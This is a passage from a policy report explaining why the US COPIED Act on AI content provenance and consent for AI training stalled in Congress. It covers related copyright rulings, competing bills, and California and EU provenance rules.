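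Some of these companies did support labelling. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft support California bill requiring watermarks on AI content* reports that all three backed a 2024 state bill that would have required watermarks in the metadata of AI-generated media and visible labels on large platforms. The bill's labelling requirements went further than those in the COPIED Act.

Their general positions on training suggest they would have opposed the consent rule. CCIA (2025) argued that existing copyright law can deal with AI and that courts should make the critical decisions. Chamber of Progress' *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) responded to a statement against unlicensed training signed by more than 10,500 creative professionals. The group warned that a licensing system would harm creativity and competition, and also wanted to wait for the courts.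 Its members include Google, Apple and Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a clear copyright exemption, arguing that American companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage because Chinese companies do not respect copyright (Fortune, 2025). An exemption would have let AI companies train on copyrighted works without consent, and without waiting for the courts to decide the question. The COPIED Act would also have settled the question without the courts, but only for marked works, and by requiring consent.

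*Copyright Law and AI Innovation*, by the software trade group BSA, defends AI training on more technical grounds. Training breaks text into small units called tokens and calculates statistical patterns across millions or billions of them. BSA argues that developers therefore do not normally use works for their expressive content, the part that copyright protects.

### What the courts have decided

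Public Knowledge and American Action Forum argued in 2024 that Congress should wait for the lawsuits then under way, which was reasonable at the time. Public Knowledge thought the news, publishing and music groups endorsing the bill must doubt they would win in court, but their endorsement did not necessarily show doubt, since an industry can pursue a lawsuit and a new law at the same time. The courts have since decided several important cases but have not settled the issue.

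The Congressional Research Service summarises the first major rulings on generative AI, which two federal judges in California issued in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that copying books to train the Claude models was fair use because the purpose was very different from that of the books and the models did not produce infringing copies that would replace them. He found that Anthropic had used the books for their "expressive qualities", contrary to BSA's general argument, but the other factors outweighed this.

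The judge also held that downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to copyright owners and their lawyers, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a different judge found that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but criticised the authors for failing to produce evidence of market harm. He suggested that authors in other cases could win by showing that AI-generated books compete with theirs, even if the new books copy nothing. The *Bartz* judge disagreed with this theory, but the Copyright Office supports it. CCIA objects that it would let copyright owners block uses that do not affect them individually.

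Rights holders won the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to develop a competing search tool. ABA Journal reported that a judge ruled against Ross in February 2025 over 2,243 of these summaries. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026.

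The court emphasised that Ross's tool selected passages from existing court opinions and did not write new text. The Congressional Research Service therefore thinks the ruling may have limited importance for generative AI. Madigan (2026) takes the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group. The question remains open in many of the more than 150 lawsuits that copyright owners have filed against AI companies in the United States.

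The *Bartz* case also suggests a limit to the consent rule. The rule would not have covered the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, because they have no machine-readable record, and it would have covered the pirated e-books only if they had carried one. Authors received their settlement under ordinary copyright law. The rule would have been more useful to news publishers, who can mark each article when they put it online.

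The Trump administration has since taken the developers' side on the law. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the Justice Department filed a brief in September 2026 supporting OpenAI against a copyright claim. In its legislative framework, published that March, the White House also took the position that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it left the decision to the courts and asked Congress not to interfere. It did suggest that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. Owners could then negotiate for payment, but they would not gain the COPIED Act's power to forbid training on a marked work.

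## Why the bill was not enacted

S. 4674 never received a vote. Neither the sponsors nor the Senate Commerce Committee appears to have explained publicly why it stalled. Many of the facts behind the possible explanations are documented, but any claim that they caused the failure is an inference.

### The record in 2024

The *Bill Sponsors* page on LegiScan, a legislative tracking site, lists Cantwell as the sponsor and only Blackburn and Heinrich as cosponsors, so no other senator signed on in almost six months. Congressional records show no action after the referral. The bill also appears to have had no House companion, a matching bill that would have let the House start its own work.

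The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the 118th Congress lists no hearing on the bill, though two hearings covered related subjects. The committee held the first, on privacy and AI, the day Cantwell introduced the bill. The second, on AI-enabled fraud, took place on 19 November, two weeks after the election, and covered how labelling, detection and disclosure could protect consumers.

After 11 July, the committee met only twice to vote on bills or nominations, on 31 July and 12 December. The December meeting dealt with nominations and Coast Guard promotions, so the July meeting was the bill's only chance of a markup. Cantwell, who chaired the committee, did not put the bill on the agenda.

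The committee approved ten other bills that day that dealt wholly or partly with AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Nine passed by voice vote, and the tenth, which would have established a national AI research resource, passed 19 to 7.

Most of the bills that the committee approved assigned work to government agencies. One required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, and another required the Commerce Department to run a public awareness campaign about AI. The COPIED Act's sections on standards, research and public education were similar, but most of the approved bills had no obvious counterpart to its consent rule or its duties for toolmakers and platforms.

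### Lack of time

Within a week of the bill's introduction, the law firm Mintz called its passage in that Congress unlikely and warned that time was running out for any AI bill. The firm also pointed to disagreement over how to regulate AI without harming innovation or free speech. The little time left in the session made enactment in 2024 very difficult.

The COPIED Act's late introduction does not fully explain why it missed the July markup. The committee approved the VET Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 4769) that day, less than three weeks after its introduction. The Senate numbers bills in order of introduction, so the VET Act was newer than the COPIED Act (S. 4674). But the VET Act was also much less demanding, since its guidelines would have been voluntary.

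### The committee's priorities

Cantwell's committee put more effort into other subjects. It worked for nearly two years on a law to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, and President Biden signed it in May 2024. At the July markup, members voted 14 to 12 for an amendment to provide $7 billion for a programme that helped poorer households pay for broadband.

In December, Cantwell got a set of telecommunications measures into the annual defence bill, including $3.08 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks. A bill can become law this way without a committee vote. The Commerce Committee had reported only three of its bills that became law within larger ones during that Congress. Many of the bills enacted this way were aviation proposals that became part of the FAA law.

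Cantwell could therefore have sought to include the COPIED Act in the defence bill, although other negotiators would have had to agree. There is no public sign that she tried. This suggests that she saw the act as a proposal that still needed support, rather than one to pass that year. The News/Media Alliance, which supported the act, offered to help refine its text, which is consistent with this reading.

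### Copyright and the Judiciary Committee

Senate rules assign copyright to the Judiciary Committee, which has received other bills on copyright and AI training. Copyright is not among the 19 subjects the rules assign to the Commerce Committee.

The sponsors wrote the COPIED Act as a consumer protection law that would not have amended the Copyright Act. Consumer protection falls within the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction, but permission to use a work is normally a copyright question. Public Knowledge complained that the bill came from "the wrong policymakers".

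If the Commerce Committee had approved the bill, a senator on the Judiciary Committee could have objected to passing it without debate. The overlap between the two committees is documented, but there is no evidence that anyone on the Judiciary Committee objected or that Cantwell held the bill back for this reason.

### Breadth and industry resistance

To support the bill's NIST standards for provenance, a senator also had to support liability for platforms and limits on AI training. Critics such as the Foundation for American Innovation thought the bill was too broad, but the committee never debated it, so nobody knows whether its breadth lost it votes.

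The evidence that industry resistance stopped the bill is weaker, because the large technology companies appear to have said nothing about it publicly. Their views on fair use make private opposition plausible, and they might have seen no need to attack a bill that was not moving. But with no record of the companies fighting the bill, it would be wrong to say that they defeated it.

### The low success rate of all bills

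Only about 13 per cent of the bills that the Commerce Committee received in the 118th Congress became law, alone or as part of a larger bill. Bills that the committee approved often failed too. At least four of the AI bills from the July markup, including the VET Artificial Intelligence Act, cleared the committee but did not become law in that Congress.

These numbers show that the COPIED Act's failure needs no special cause, though they do not explain why it failed while another bill passed. A bill with three sponsors, no House companion and less than six months to pass would usually fail, even if nobody opposed it.

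### Comparison with the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, introduced it a few weeks before the COPIED Act. The committee held a field hearing on such images on 26 June 2024 and approved the bill on 31 July. The Senate passed it that year, but the House did not.

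Cruz reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and it became law on 19 May. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's bill tracker, *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), gives the later history of both that bill and the COPIED Act.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | COPIED Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Intimate images published without consent | Provenance records and AI use of marked works |
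| Main duty for platforms | Remove an image within 48 hours | Do not remove provenance information |
| Committee action on 31 July 2024 | Approved by voice vote | None |
| Senate vote in 2024 | Passed | None |
| Senate support after reintroduction | Cruz, Klobuchar and 20 others | Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich |
| House bill after reintroduction | H.R. 633, from María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean | None known |
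| Outcome | Law on 19 May 2025 | In committee in August 2026 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress was willing to put duties on online platforms. It covered a narrow kind of harm with identifiable victims, and a senator could vote for it without taking a position on copyright or on how companies train AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill because it expected platforms to delete lawful posts when they didn't have time to check each complaint. Even so, the House passed it 409 to 2, after First Lady Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

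In 2024, Cantwell chaired the committee and her bill received no vote, while Cruz was in the minority and his bill passed the Senate, so control of the committee does not explain the different results that year. It probably helped Cruz in 2025, when he had become chair. The larger difference was that Cruz's bill had many Senate cosponsors and support from members of both parties in the House. A single comparison cannot separate the effect of that support from the effect of the bill's narrower subject, which probably helped attract it.

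### The second attempt in 2025

Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich reintroduced the COPIED Act as S. 1396 on 9 April 2025. Its text matches the 2024 version except for the year in the title. Even the drafting errors remain, as section 1 refers to a table of contents that does not exist and the definition of watermarking lacks its final full stop. The sponsors did not add a fair use exception, narrow the platform ban or clarify whether the consent rule covered public-domain works.

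By the time the bill was reintroduced, Republicans had won control of the Senate, so Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee and Cantwell was its senior Democrat. The committee's press release on the reintroduction incorrectly called her the chair.

According to IPO, S. 1396 was still in committee on 12 August 2026, with the same two cosponsors and no House bill. Giella mentioned it in an article of 26 November 2026, but only as one of the bills introduced in that Congress. There is no sign of any action since. Unless Congress acts in the next few weeks, S. 1396 will lapse on 3 January 2027, as its predecessor did two years earlier.

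This second failure weakens the argument that the 2024 bill simply ran out of time. S. 1396 had almost 20 months and got no further than the 2024 bill. Cantwell's loss of the chair may have hurt S. 1396, but Blackburn belonged to the new majority and could have pressed for a vote. The bill had not gained a single cosponsor by August 2026, which suggests that a lack of support mattered in both Congresses.

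### Blackburn's 2026 draft

In March 2026, Blackburn put the proposal into a much larger draft AI bill with the acronym TRUMP AMERICA AI. Its 17 titles cover subjects including children's online safety, product liability for AI, the effects of AI on jobs, and the repeal of Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Title XIV of Blackburn's draft repeats the COPIED Act's provisions on standards, labelling, removal, consent and enforcement almost word for word, with a new year in the Act's name. Blackburn left out the opening statement of the sponsors' concerns and moved some general provisions elsewhere in the draft.

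In a practical change outside Title XIV, most of the draft would take effect 180 days after enactment. Platforms and AI developers would have about six months to prepare for the removal bans and the consent rule, instead of none.

Title XV of Blackburn's draft also provides that copying protected works without permission to train AI "shall not constitute fair use". A developer would therefore need permission to train on any copyrighted work, marked or not, and owners would have much less need of the consent rule. The rule could still matter to an owner who had not registered a work and so could not yet sue for copyright infringement.

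This put the draft in direct conflict with the White House, which asked Congress that same month to leave fair use to the courts. In June, a spokesperson for Blackburn told Roll Call that she was negotiating the text of an AI package with the White House. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the spokesperson named children's online safety, age verification and the NO FAKES Act as parts of the package, but not the COPIED Act. The COPIED Act was evidently not one of the parts Blackburn chose to promote, though she may not have dropped it. In late November, Giella still referred to the March text as a discussion draft.

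### The bill's aims in other legislation

Congress has made more progress on restricting imitation of people's voices and faces. The NO FAKES Act would give people a property right in their own voice and likeness, so the singer in the earlier example could demand that a platform remove the fake song. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Unlike the COPIED Act, it has exceptions for parody, news and documentaries, and a procedure for users who think a platform removed their content by mistake. It has 15 Senate cosponsors and a House companion.

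Roll Call reports that Cruz, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla raised concerns about NO FAKES at the markup, mostly over free speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that platforms would remove lawful content to avoid penalties, which can reach $750,000 per work. TikTok and YouTube support the bill. It advanced even though the industry was divided, so opposition from part of the industry is not enough to keep a bill in committee.

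Two other bills would help owners find out whether developers have trained AI on their works:

- The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used a work obtain a subpoena for the developer's records. In the version in Blackburn's draft, a court could presume that a developer copied the work if the developer ignored the subpoena. Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026.
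- The CLEAR Act would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights of the copyrighted works they used for training. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced it on 10 February 2026, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), an intellectual property advocacy group.

Both bills were still in committee in August 2026. Neither would require consent for training, though an owner could use the information to bring a copyright claim. The COPIED Act, by contrast, would have given owners a right to refuse but no way to discover what a developer had used.

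News publishers have also turned to a newer proposal, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which deals with the transparency of AI bots. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján, both members of the Commerce Committee, introduced it in November 2026. Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026) reports that 131 organisations, including news publishers and technology companies, signed a letter supporting it. The COPIED Act never had a public coalition of that size.

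### Provenance rules in California and the European Union

California has gone further than Congress on provenance. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires companies with widely used AI generators to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate. The COPIED Act would have left that choice to the user. In 2025, California moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 1 January 2027. These platforms must show users available provenance data and may not knowingly strip it. This ban is close to the COPIED Act's, but because it covers only knowing removal, it gives platforms more protection when they remove the data by accident.

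The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The original law set 2 August 2026 as the start date. Like California's law, this rule does not require companies to get the owner's consent before training AI on a work.
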